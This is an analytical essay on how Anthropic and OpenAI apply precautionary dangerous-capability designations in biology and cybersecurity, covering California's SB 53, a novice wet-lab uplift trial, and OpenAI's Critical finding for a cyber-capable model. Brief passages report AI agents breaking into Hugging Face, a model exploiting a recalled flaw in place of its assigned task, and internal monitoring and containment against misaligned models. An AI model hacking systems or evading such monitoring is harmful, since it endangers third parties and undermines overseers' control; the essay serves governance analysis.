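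The purpose of the promise counts against the literal reading. Defining the next level in advance would let Anthropic recognise a more serious danger before it arrived. A company that can't tell whether it has reached ASL-3 needs that preparation just as much as one that knows it has. The literal reading also gives a company a reason to test weakly, because the less it learns about its model, the longer it can put off defining the next level.

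A change in what Anthropic's safety levels mean causes a further problem for the reader's defence. A spokesperson told the article's author that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The levels now referred to sets of safeguards, so in that sense Anthropic clearly did reach ASL-3 in May 2025, when it switched the safeguards on. The defence works only with the older meaning, and the spokesperson did not use that defence in the published replies.

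A better answer for Anthropic was that the promise was no longer in force, because the company had dropped it in version 2.1 of the policy, about seven weeks before the release. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic had replaced it with a commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds after moving up a level. The web page that lists the policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026) mentions the new commitment but not that it replaced an older one, and describes version 2.1 as "minor updates". Anthropic therefore probably did not breach the policy in force when it released Opus 4, but it is still fair to complain that the company withdrew a promise without drawing much attention to the change.

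The practical effect of the withdrawal is harder to judge. After the article appeared, Anthropic told its author that the policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. The author replied that Anthropic had also originally promised to define "warning sign evaluations" before training an ASL-3 model. If the author is right about the timing, a label applied at release could not settle whether Anthropic had kept its promise. Anthropic would have had to define the evaluations before there was a finished model to test, so it would have had to act on a forecast.

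Better drafting can avoid much of this uncertainty. Anthropic's replacement commitment applies "whenever we upgrade to a new set of Required Safeguards". Because the trigger is the company's own action, the commitment applies whether the designation is precautionary or based on a proven threshold crossing.

A developer can also do what a threshold would require without first determining that a model has crossed it. Anthropic's policy in early 2026 required a written case on misalignment risks for any model that crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all later models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Critics could still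 dispute the report's quality, but they had much less reason to argue about whether Anthropic was required to write one.

### What California's law adds

When Anthropic and OpenAI made their biology designations in 2025, a company that broke its framework mainly risked its reputation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has since added legal penalties. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

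California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they define thresholds and apply safeguards, including for models they use only internally. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they are following their framework. *Section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

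A company's duty to comply is only as strict as the framework it writes. If the framework requires safeguards for models that "reach" a threshold, the Attorney General would presumably have to prove that the model reached it. The Attorney General would face the same difficulties as any other critic, but would have legal powers to demand evidence. If the framework requires safeguards whenever staff can't rule out a crossing, the Attorney General would only have to show that staff had no adequate case for ruling it out.

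Anthropic may have avoided a legal duty to follow its stricter rule. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. On this account, the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. A court might disagree, because the law defines a framework by its function, as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition. Even if Anthropic has no legal duty to comply with the policy, false statements about it could still violate the ban on misleading the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

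Companies can also change their frameworks, but the law requires them to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's own rule is stricter and requires it to publish changes before they take effect. A company could lawfully drop a promise like the one about ASL-4, as long as it published the change and its reasons on time. Johnston complained to Nolan that the law sets a low standard, since companies can choose their own plan and change it as needed, provided they don't violate it or lie about it.

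### Can "we are treating it as High" be false?

When OpenAI says it is treating a model as High, it is describing its own conduct. The statement could be false if the company fails to apply the High safeguards, but it does not become false if the model turns out to be harmless. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that the designation was "activating the associated safeguards". If one of those safeguards was missing, that sentence could be misleading even though nobody knows whether the model is over the threshold.

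The reasons a company gives could also be false. It might say it lacks definitive evidence when an internal study has settled the question, or say it can't rule out a crossing when its staff already have, because it wants its model to seem more powerful. Outsiders would need internal documents or a witness to prove either. California's SB 53 offers witnesses some protection by barring developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations to the Attorney General.

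Executives sometimes claim more than their companies' documents support. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while OpenAI said in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence of this. The post was accurate if Altman was describing how OpenAI had classified the model, but if he was describing its ability, he asserted something the company had not established. A penalty seems unlikely because the post, if anything, overstated the danger, and the Attorney General would have to show that the difference was material.

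The ban also has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments to the bill. The exception does not cover the separate duty to comply. If a court decided that OpenAI's framework did require misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, the exception might excuse OpenAI's assurance that it was complying with the law, but not a failure to follow the framework.

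No regulator appears to have ruled on this. In February 2026, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July and mentioned no ruling. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. One open question is whether a court would hold a company to the ordinary meaning of an ambiguous rule or accept the company's account of what the rule meant.

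### A shield, or compliance under uncertainty

A sceptic could argue that precautionary designation lets a developer get credit for caution while admitting almost nothing. The developer can point to its safeguards when critics call the model dangerous, but if they say that a further duty now applies, it can reply that nobody has determined whether the model crossed the threshold.

The reply is that a developer can defeat the most serious allegation only by doing what the framework requires. A driver who can't read a speed limit sign and keeps to the lowest plausible limit isn't evading the law. If the developer applies the safeguards properly, the public is as well protected as it would be if the model were proven to have crossed the threshold.

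The alternatives to a precautionary designation could also be worse. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A precautionary designation relieves some of the pressure, because a company can admit that it is unsure without stopping work. But if the safeguards are not ready, the pressure to declare the model safe returns.

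There is little sign that Anthropic or OpenAI adopted precautionary designations in 2025 to protect themselves from accusations. Anthropic said it wanted to gain experience with the safeguards, and SB 53 was not yet law. Companies now have more reason to word these designations carefully, because "we are treating this model as High" and "this model is High" may create different legal duties.

A precautionary designation also doesn't excuse procedural breaches, which are the kind Anthropic has admitted to. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, though it considered the risk minimal. Outsiders would have struggled to discover either lapse.

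The sceptic's charge therefore fails where the designation brings in adequate safeguards, but it has force where a company relies on its own uncertainty to avoid a further duty. A company could answer the charge by accepting, with every precautionary designation, all the duties that a proven crossing would bring, including reports and disclosures. Anthropic's "act as though" rule came close to this. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent, so outsiders have to check each duty separately to see whether the company has accepted it.

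## What becomes of a provisional designation, and what the threshold still tells outsiders

Anthropic applied ASL-3 only provisionally to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, so it promised to keep testing the model's weapons-related abilities. More than sixteen months later, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have withdrawn any of the 2025 biology designations or confirmed that the models had crossed the threshold. Both companies have since designated newer models in much the same way.

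### No verdict on the 2025 models

Anthropic publicly logs changes to its policy and some of the decisions it makes under that policy. As of late May 2026, it had posted nothing in the log about whether Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold.

One of the later system cards could still contain such a finding, but Anthropic's general statements make that unlikely. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models had in some cases "clearly approached" its thresholds, but it had been very uncertain whether they had "definitively passed" them. It added that it had been improving the ASL-3 safeguards since it activated them.

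OpenAI's explanations became shorter. It justified the designation of ChatGPT agent at some length, and for GPT-5 it pointed to readiness for later updates. In February 2026, in the introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote simply that it was treating the model as High in biology, like its other recent models, and using the safeguards of the GPT-5 family. There it mentioned a lack of definitive evidence only for cybersecurity, where the designation was new. (Its later Critical designation, for GPT-6 Astra, also concerned cybersecurity.)

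Neither company had much reason to find out whether its model was over the threshold. Anthropic would have kept the same safeguards if it had found that Opus 4 was over. If the model was safely below, the company could have removed the filters from one ageing product while its successors still needed them. A conclusive study would have taken months, and governments, rival developers and biosecurity researchers would have learned the most from it, but they were not making the decision.

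### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best later evidence on how much the models of that period help beginners. The study randomly assigned 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. These models included Claude Opus 4 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks.

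Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Staff gave them safety training and a set of goals but no instructions for reaching them, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core of the trial because together they model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

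Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. This difference is very weak evidence of which group did better, since two more finishers in the group with models would have reversed it.

The models did seem to help with some of the work. Of the participants with the models, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They had more trouble with DNA assembly, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample sterile.

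Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. The model accounts for differences in skill between participants and uses results from each task to inform the estimates for the others. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

| Estimate | Success with models relative to success without | 95% interval |
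|---|---|---|
| Completing the core tasks, direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Completing the core tasks, combined analysis | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, combined analysis | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

By the last of these estimates, a beginner with a model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval ranges from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, and the estimated chance of at least some benefit is about 86%.

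The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and advance registration and blind judging make it hard to bias the result. The trial's main weakness is its small number of successes.

### Why the trial leaves the threshold open

The trial is evidence that the 2025 models were below the threshold, though it does not clear them. The highest value in the intervals above is 2.62, and Anthropic had classed uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable in its trial of written planning. A fivefold uplift, which Anthropic considered dangerous, now looks unlikely for laboratory tasks like these. The result also surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks.

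But the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of a beginner's odds of completing the core tasks only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. With the 30% starting estimate from the earlier example and a 5% false positive rate, a null result lowers the chance that a model is over the threshold to about 22% if crossing it means doubling the odds, and to about 11% if it means tripling them. Either chance is still high enough to justify safeguards against a harm as large as a biological attack.

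The trial also covered only part of what the threshold describes. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and had participants carry out separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Anthropic's definition assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year, and it includes obtaining and deploying the weapon. Models may help more with planning and purchasing than with handling cells, or they may fail at those stages too. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

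A small advantage on each task could also build up over a long project. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely at each of six independent steps, it would make success at all six about 7.5 times as likely. The trial shows no sign of this buildup. Its combined estimate for completing all three core tasks is slightly lower than its estimate for a typical single task, though three tasks are fewer than a long project would involve.

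The trial's best estimate is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit, so the trial does not confirm that the models crossed the threshold either. Even a precise ratio of 1.4 would be open to dispute, because neither company has said how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful".

Anthropic drew a similar conclusion in February 2026, when it wrote that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" but that the results "remain ambiguous". It did not name the trial, but it may have meant this one, which Hong and colleagues had published six days earlier. Anthropic also complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. That was true of this trial, whose last session took place in August 2025. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

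### A label that covers almost every model

If nobody resolves a precautionary designation, it can become permanent, and newer models can inherit the doubt. Outsiders then learn less from the label.

Developers often judge a new model by comparing it with an old one. This works well if they know the old model's status, because a model no more capable than one safely below the threshold must also be below it, and a model at least as capable as one over the threshold must also be over it. But if the old model's status is unknown, a similar new model's status is unknown too, and the developer can carry the same uncertainty from release to release without ever determining whether a model has crossed the threshold.

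This seems to be happening with Anthropic's smaller models. In May 2025 it kept Claude Sonnet 4 on ASL-2, but in October 2026 it treated the newly released Claude Haiku 5.5 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that it used only automated tests for this threshold because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier. The model scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 or better, but below Claude Opus 5. Yet Anthropic had judged that Sonnet 5 gave only limited uplift to attackers who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this.

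So the designation now covers both a small model that may well be below the threshold and Claude Opus 5.5, which is far more capable than anything Anthropic sold in 2025. It may be right to protect both. But a government official can't tell from the number of designations whether chatbots can now help beginners make weapons.

A precautionary rule does help outsiders in one way, by making the absence of a label more informative. Suppose 40 of 100 models are over a threshold. One developer labels only the models it has proved are over, which is 20 of them. Another labels every model it cannot rule out, which is 80 models, including all 40 that are over.

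| Rule | Labelled models that are over the threshold | Unlabelled models that are over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Label only proven crossings | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Label whatever the developer cannot rule out | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |

Under the first rule, every labelled model is dangerous, but so are a quarter of the unlabelled ones. Under the second, a label is only weak evidence of danger, but users can be confident that an unlabelled model is below the threshold. The second rule is better for public safety because the worst mistake is to leave a dangerous model unprotected.

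This advantage holds only if the developer rules models out carefully, which Anthropic did not clearly do for Sonnet 4, and if some models still lack the designation. Once even the smallest new model has the designation, it no longer distinguishes one new model from another.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic has conceded much of this criticism. When it introduced version 3 of its policy in February 2026, it explained that it had hoped its thresholds would force the company to build safeguards in time and would mark moments when it could show other companies and governments that everyone needed to act. It thought the thresholds had achieved the first aim but largely not the second.

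Anthropic blamed a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had applied safeguards as a precaution, and it admitted that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

If a company reports that its model has given beginners the ability to make a biological weapon, lawmakers have a reason to regulate every company with a similar model. If it reports only that it can't rule this out, its competitors can reply that they have no such evidence about theirs. The uncertainty is a good reason for one company to protect its own model, but a much weaker reason for others to accept requirements they did not choose.

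But the precautionary designations did not create this problem. Lawmakers would have known no more about what Opus 4 could do if Anthropic had held it back or released it under ASL-2.

The designations may have prolonged the problem, because with the safeguards in place, Anthropic could launch each new model without settling the status of the last one. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct. But he thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reliably reach the right answer for Opus 5.

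### What version 3 replaced

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: the ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the policy's higher standards alone. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

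In version 3 of its safety framework, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but says it cannot commit to following all of its recommendations on its own. It promises to delay a model only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in developing extremely capable AI. In an amendment that April, it clarified that it can still pause at other times.

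The new policy has no equivalent of the 2025 "act as though" rule, but this changes little in practice for weapons that beginners might make. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that can help beginners make such weapons. It has also kept applying them to models that it only treats as having that ability, so safeguards that began as provisional are now its standing arrangement.

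The change could matter more at higher levels. Under version 3, doubt about whether a model has crossed a higher threshold no longer triggers a fixed set of requirements such as ASL-4. Instead, Anthropic must publish Risk Reports every three to six months that explain its reasoning and discuss whether it believes its models have crossed the relevant thresholds.

Outsiders may learn more from a good Risk Report than from a label, because Anthropic can describe how confident it is and why. But a report gives them less to hold the company to. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report covers extremely capable models and leaves out important information, and in February 2026 it said its models did not yet require one.

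### The two thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons and is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold without its nuclear and radiological parts. CB-2 covers new weapons that could cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

| Model | CB-1 | CB-2 | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Treated as having the ability | Not reached | Filters aimed at known weapons |
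| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Treated as having the ability | Not reached | Broader limits that also cover some legitimate biology research |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | Treated as having the ability | Not reached | Same as Opus 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | Treated as having the ability | Not reached | Same as Opus 5 |

Anthropic states only how it treats a model with respect to CB-1, writing of Opus 5 that "we treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities", whereas for CB-2 it reports a finding that the model falls short. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, comes closest to confirming that a model crossed CB-1, describing the threshold as "likely crossed". Even if Anthropic agreed, that would be little evidence that Opus 4, a much weaker model, had crossed it.

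CB-2 is the threshold that still separates models Anthropic has ruled out from those it has not, but CB-2 too is becoming harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2. In February, it had meant the ability to "significantly help" attackers such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under the revised wording, which Anthropic kept in its July policy, the model must be able to replace expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. A well-funded team could use such a model to design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of those specialists.

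The new definition is more specific, and Anthropic said it better reflected the threat it was worried about. It is also harder to meet in one respect, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. Mythos 5 might have met the February definition, but that one was harder to meet in another respect, because it required weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons that are only comparable. Anthropic published the change, but a reader who knows only that Mythos 5 "did not cross CB-2" would miss how much that result depends on the definition.

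The evidence for CB-2 is also hard for outsiders to reproduce. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the finding for Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026, more than three months before Mythos 5.1 came out.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 was below the CB-2 threshold but still gave it broader safeguards than that finding required, limiting biology research that could be used for good or harm. These safeguards resemble what Anthropic's policy calls for once a model reaches CB-2, which is protection at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. Outsiders would therefore learn more about how worried Anthropic is from the safeguards on its models than from the models' official status.

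### Protection before proof

Defenders of precautionary designation can reply to critics that a threshold is meant to get safeguards in place before a model causes harm, and that a developer that waits for proof will usually be too late. Hong and colleagues published their results almost nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. If Anthropic had sold the model under ASL-2 while waiting for the results, the public would have gone without the stronger protections for those months, and the trial still would not have settled the matter.

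Using the safeguards early also seems to have improved them. Anthropic reports that meeting the ASL-3 standard led it to develop more accurate filters at a reasonable cost, and that some other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, and it might have made some of these improvements without a designation. Still, engineers learn things from millions of real conversations that they can't learn in a test, and it is better for them to make mistakes while the model is probably not yet dangerous.

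This is a convincing reason to switch the safeguards on, but a much weaker reason to leave the question open afterwards, because a developer can keep studying a model after protecting it. The developer could also say, at least roughly, how likely it thinks a crossing is. If it wrote "We are treating this model as over the threshold and think it probably is", the safeguards would be the same as under the present wording, and outsiders would learn far more.

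### What false alarms cost biologists

Safeguards also create problems for people with good reasons to ask about dangerous biology, such as vaccine researchers and hospital laboratories. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic acknowledged that its filters might sometimes block legitimate questions. It tried to limit this by aiming them at long, multi-step help with making a weapon rather than at single facts anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

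Even an accurate filter will mostly block innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million biology conversations are dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It would block 95 dangerous conversations and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the blocked conversations would be legitimate. That may be justified to prevent a biological attack. But if the model is well below the threshold, the 95 blocked attackers would have gained little from it, and the filter would block about 5,000 legitimate conversations for almost no benefit.

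These burdens grow the longer a provisional designation lasts. Biologists have a stake in the unfinished testing because a finding that a model was safely below the threshold could restore their access to some of what the filters block. Anthropic's exemptions for vetted organisations help established institutions but probably do less for a student or a small laboratory that only occasionally needs an answer.

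Broader safeguards restrict more legitimate research. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use in September 2026 with additional limits that stop it from performing certain biology tasks. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic accepts that its limits cover research that could do good. A biologist who finds Opus 5.5 too restrictive can switch to Sonnet 5.5, which has narrower filters, but Anthropic found that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks.

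## The same reasoning in cybersecurity and at the Critical level

OpenAI first made a precautionary designation outside biology in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. It did the same in March for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model. On 7 August it wrote that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards at High but for a halt to development at Critical.

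### What is different about cybersecurity

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, in many hardened and critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

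The first designation, of GPT-5.3-Codex, was based on modest evidence, as were those of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The model barely beat its predecessor on one of OpenAI's three main tests and equalled it on another. By September, OpenAI had retired both tests because its models had saturated them.

High capability in cybersecurity also requires more internal safeguards than High capability in biology. OpenAI must protect against a misaligned model before using it on a large scale inside the company. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of neglecting this duty with GPT-5.3-Codex. A precautionary High designation in cybersecurity can therefore slow OpenAI's own engineers as well as its customers.

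The most important difference from biology is that testers can attempt the dangerous act itself. Nobody can ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, but a company can give a model a real browser on an isolated machine and see whether the model breaks into it. Models below the threshold will rarely produce a working exploit against a well-defended target, so a success is close to direct proof of the ability and far stronger evidence than a high score on a written exam.

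### From doubt to a finding in 25 days

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments, and called the evaluations preliminary. It did not say it was "treating" Astra as Critical, the word it had used for its High designations. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

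The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* contains most of the evidence. OpenAI (2026) compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had previously assessed as High but not Critical.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware, run by the security company Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, also run by Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Breaking software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
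| Working out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser-engine flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on that version was 31.5%, and it also found two zero-days during the test.

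The most persuasive tests were attacks on widely used, hardened products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering technical ideas. After 29 hours, it broke out of a browser's sandbox, which keeps malicious web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

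Even this evidence does not perfectly fit the definition, which requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's experts described one browser and one operating system. Irregular found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including a severe one that let outsiders read and change data, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI had to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection counts as "hardened".

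OpenAI was probably right to resolve that doubt in favour of Critical. A model that can defeat a current browser within two days, without expert technical guidance, is close enough to the described danger that a dispute over the word "many" should not delay safeguards. Still, OpenAI made a finding here, which it has not done for any of its 2025 biology designations. The tests took weeks, and experts could watch the model use the capability.

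### What "cannot rule out" required in August

For the 25 days in between, OpenAI had a model that might have been Critical. Three rules in its framework could have applied, each with a different trigger.

| Trigger | What OpenAI has to do | Did it apply on 7 August? |
|---|---|---|
| A model "appears likely" to cross a threshold | Start work on the safeguards | Probably |
| A model is "forecasted to reach" Critical | Add safeguards during development | Arguably |
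| A model reaches Critical | Halt development until standards for safeguards and security exist, and keep the risk sufficiently low during development | Not without a finding |

"Cannot rule out" does not match any of these triggers. A company might be unable to rule out something it considers unlikely. Read literally, the framework did not require OpenAI to halt work on Astra in August, and it may have required the company only to begin preparing safeguards.

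OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, added protection for the model's weights, and began monitoring everything the model did with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. The framework's clause on Critical models calls for a halt, but OpenAI let compliant work continue. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some training and testing of Astra met the new rules, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

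Anthropic's 2025 "act as though" rule would have required a developer to treat the same doubt as a finding. If OpenAI had combined that rule with its own Critical clause, it would have had to stop all further development on 7 August unless its standards already existed. The difference between the two companies' rules mattered little in biology, where both had safeguards ready, but it could have determined whether Astra's training continued.

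OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an incident that did not involve Astra. It attributed the wider slowdown to both the incident and the doubts about Astra, so the pause does not clearly show how the company responds to a possible Critical model.

### Had OpenAI specified a Critical standard?

Once OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it could no longer rely on the distinction between being unable to rule out that level and finding that the model had reached it. It had to stop developing the model unless it had specified safeguard and security standards for that level. The word "until" in the clause setting this requirement implies that no such standards existed in April 2025. OpenAI also wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

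OpenAI does not appear to have published that update in time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a revision was under way, and OpenAI promised one in its own post that day. When OpenAI announced the finding two weeks later, the words "Preparedness Framework" in *Path to Astra* linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the page for the April 2025 version. The company released Astra on 3 September under the same definition of Critical.

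Missing the update does not prove a breach, because OpenAI had only said it expected to make one. The halt clause is stricter, but it doesn't require the standards to be public or part of the framework, so OpenAI could argue that it had specified them in August. By then it required stronger isolation for any system running model-written code, and network controls designed so that one failure would not open a path to the internet. Under its monitoring rules, if the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

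The timing is consistent with this defence. OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place before it restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) on 28 August. It designated Astra Critical four days later. If those requirements were the Critical standard, OpenAI had met the condition for continuing before the clause took effect.

But OpenAI never identified these measures as the Critical standard, and *Path to Astra* does not mention the halt clause. For release, it concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the same test that applies at High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticised that phrase for fitting any level of danger. If a Critical standard is the High standard plus whatever measures the company has recently adopted, the halt clause will seldom stop anything, because the company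 can satisfy it by describing what it already does.

OpenAI had apparently specified demanding measures but had not published a standard that outsiders could check them against. It could have answered the question with one sentence saying which document met the condition and on what date.

Anyone trying to enforce the halt clause under California's duty to comply would also first have to show that the clause belongs to the framework the law covers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code. That framework applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI described as including internal practices that go beyond the law.

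### When precaution becomes expensive

The cut-off given earlier for applying safeguards is *C* / (*C* + *L*), where *C* is the burden of needless safeguards and *L* is the net harm they avert if the model is over the threshold. At High, *C* is often small because the company reuses filters it has already built. At Critical, it includes idle researchers, delayed products and possibly falling behind competitors. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone increased the computation used to run models by about 20% where it was applied.

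The safeguards also restrict customers. Under its default settings, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

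But *L* grows too, because OpenAI's description of the Critical risk includes one person or group hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. The result depends on which of the two grows faster. The table starts from the earlier invented values of 1 and 50, with the added assumption that a halt costs 20 times as much as High safeguards.

| Case | *C* | *L* | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
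| High | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Critical, harm 4 times as large | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| Critical, harm 20 times as large | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Critical, harm 100 times as large | 20 | 5,000 | 0.4% |

A more burdensome response therefore doesn't by itself justify waiting for more evidence. If the harm grows as fast as the burden, the company should act at the same level of doubt as before.

A company will find it much harder to act on precaution at the Critical level than at High. If it halts development whenever it sees a 5% chance that a model is Critical, and its estimates are accurate, 19 of every 20 halts will be false alarms. A false alarm at High means some blocked questions and a filter that was running anyway, but at Critical it means stopping the company's most valuable project while rivals continue. Managers will also remember the earlier halts that proved unnecessary.

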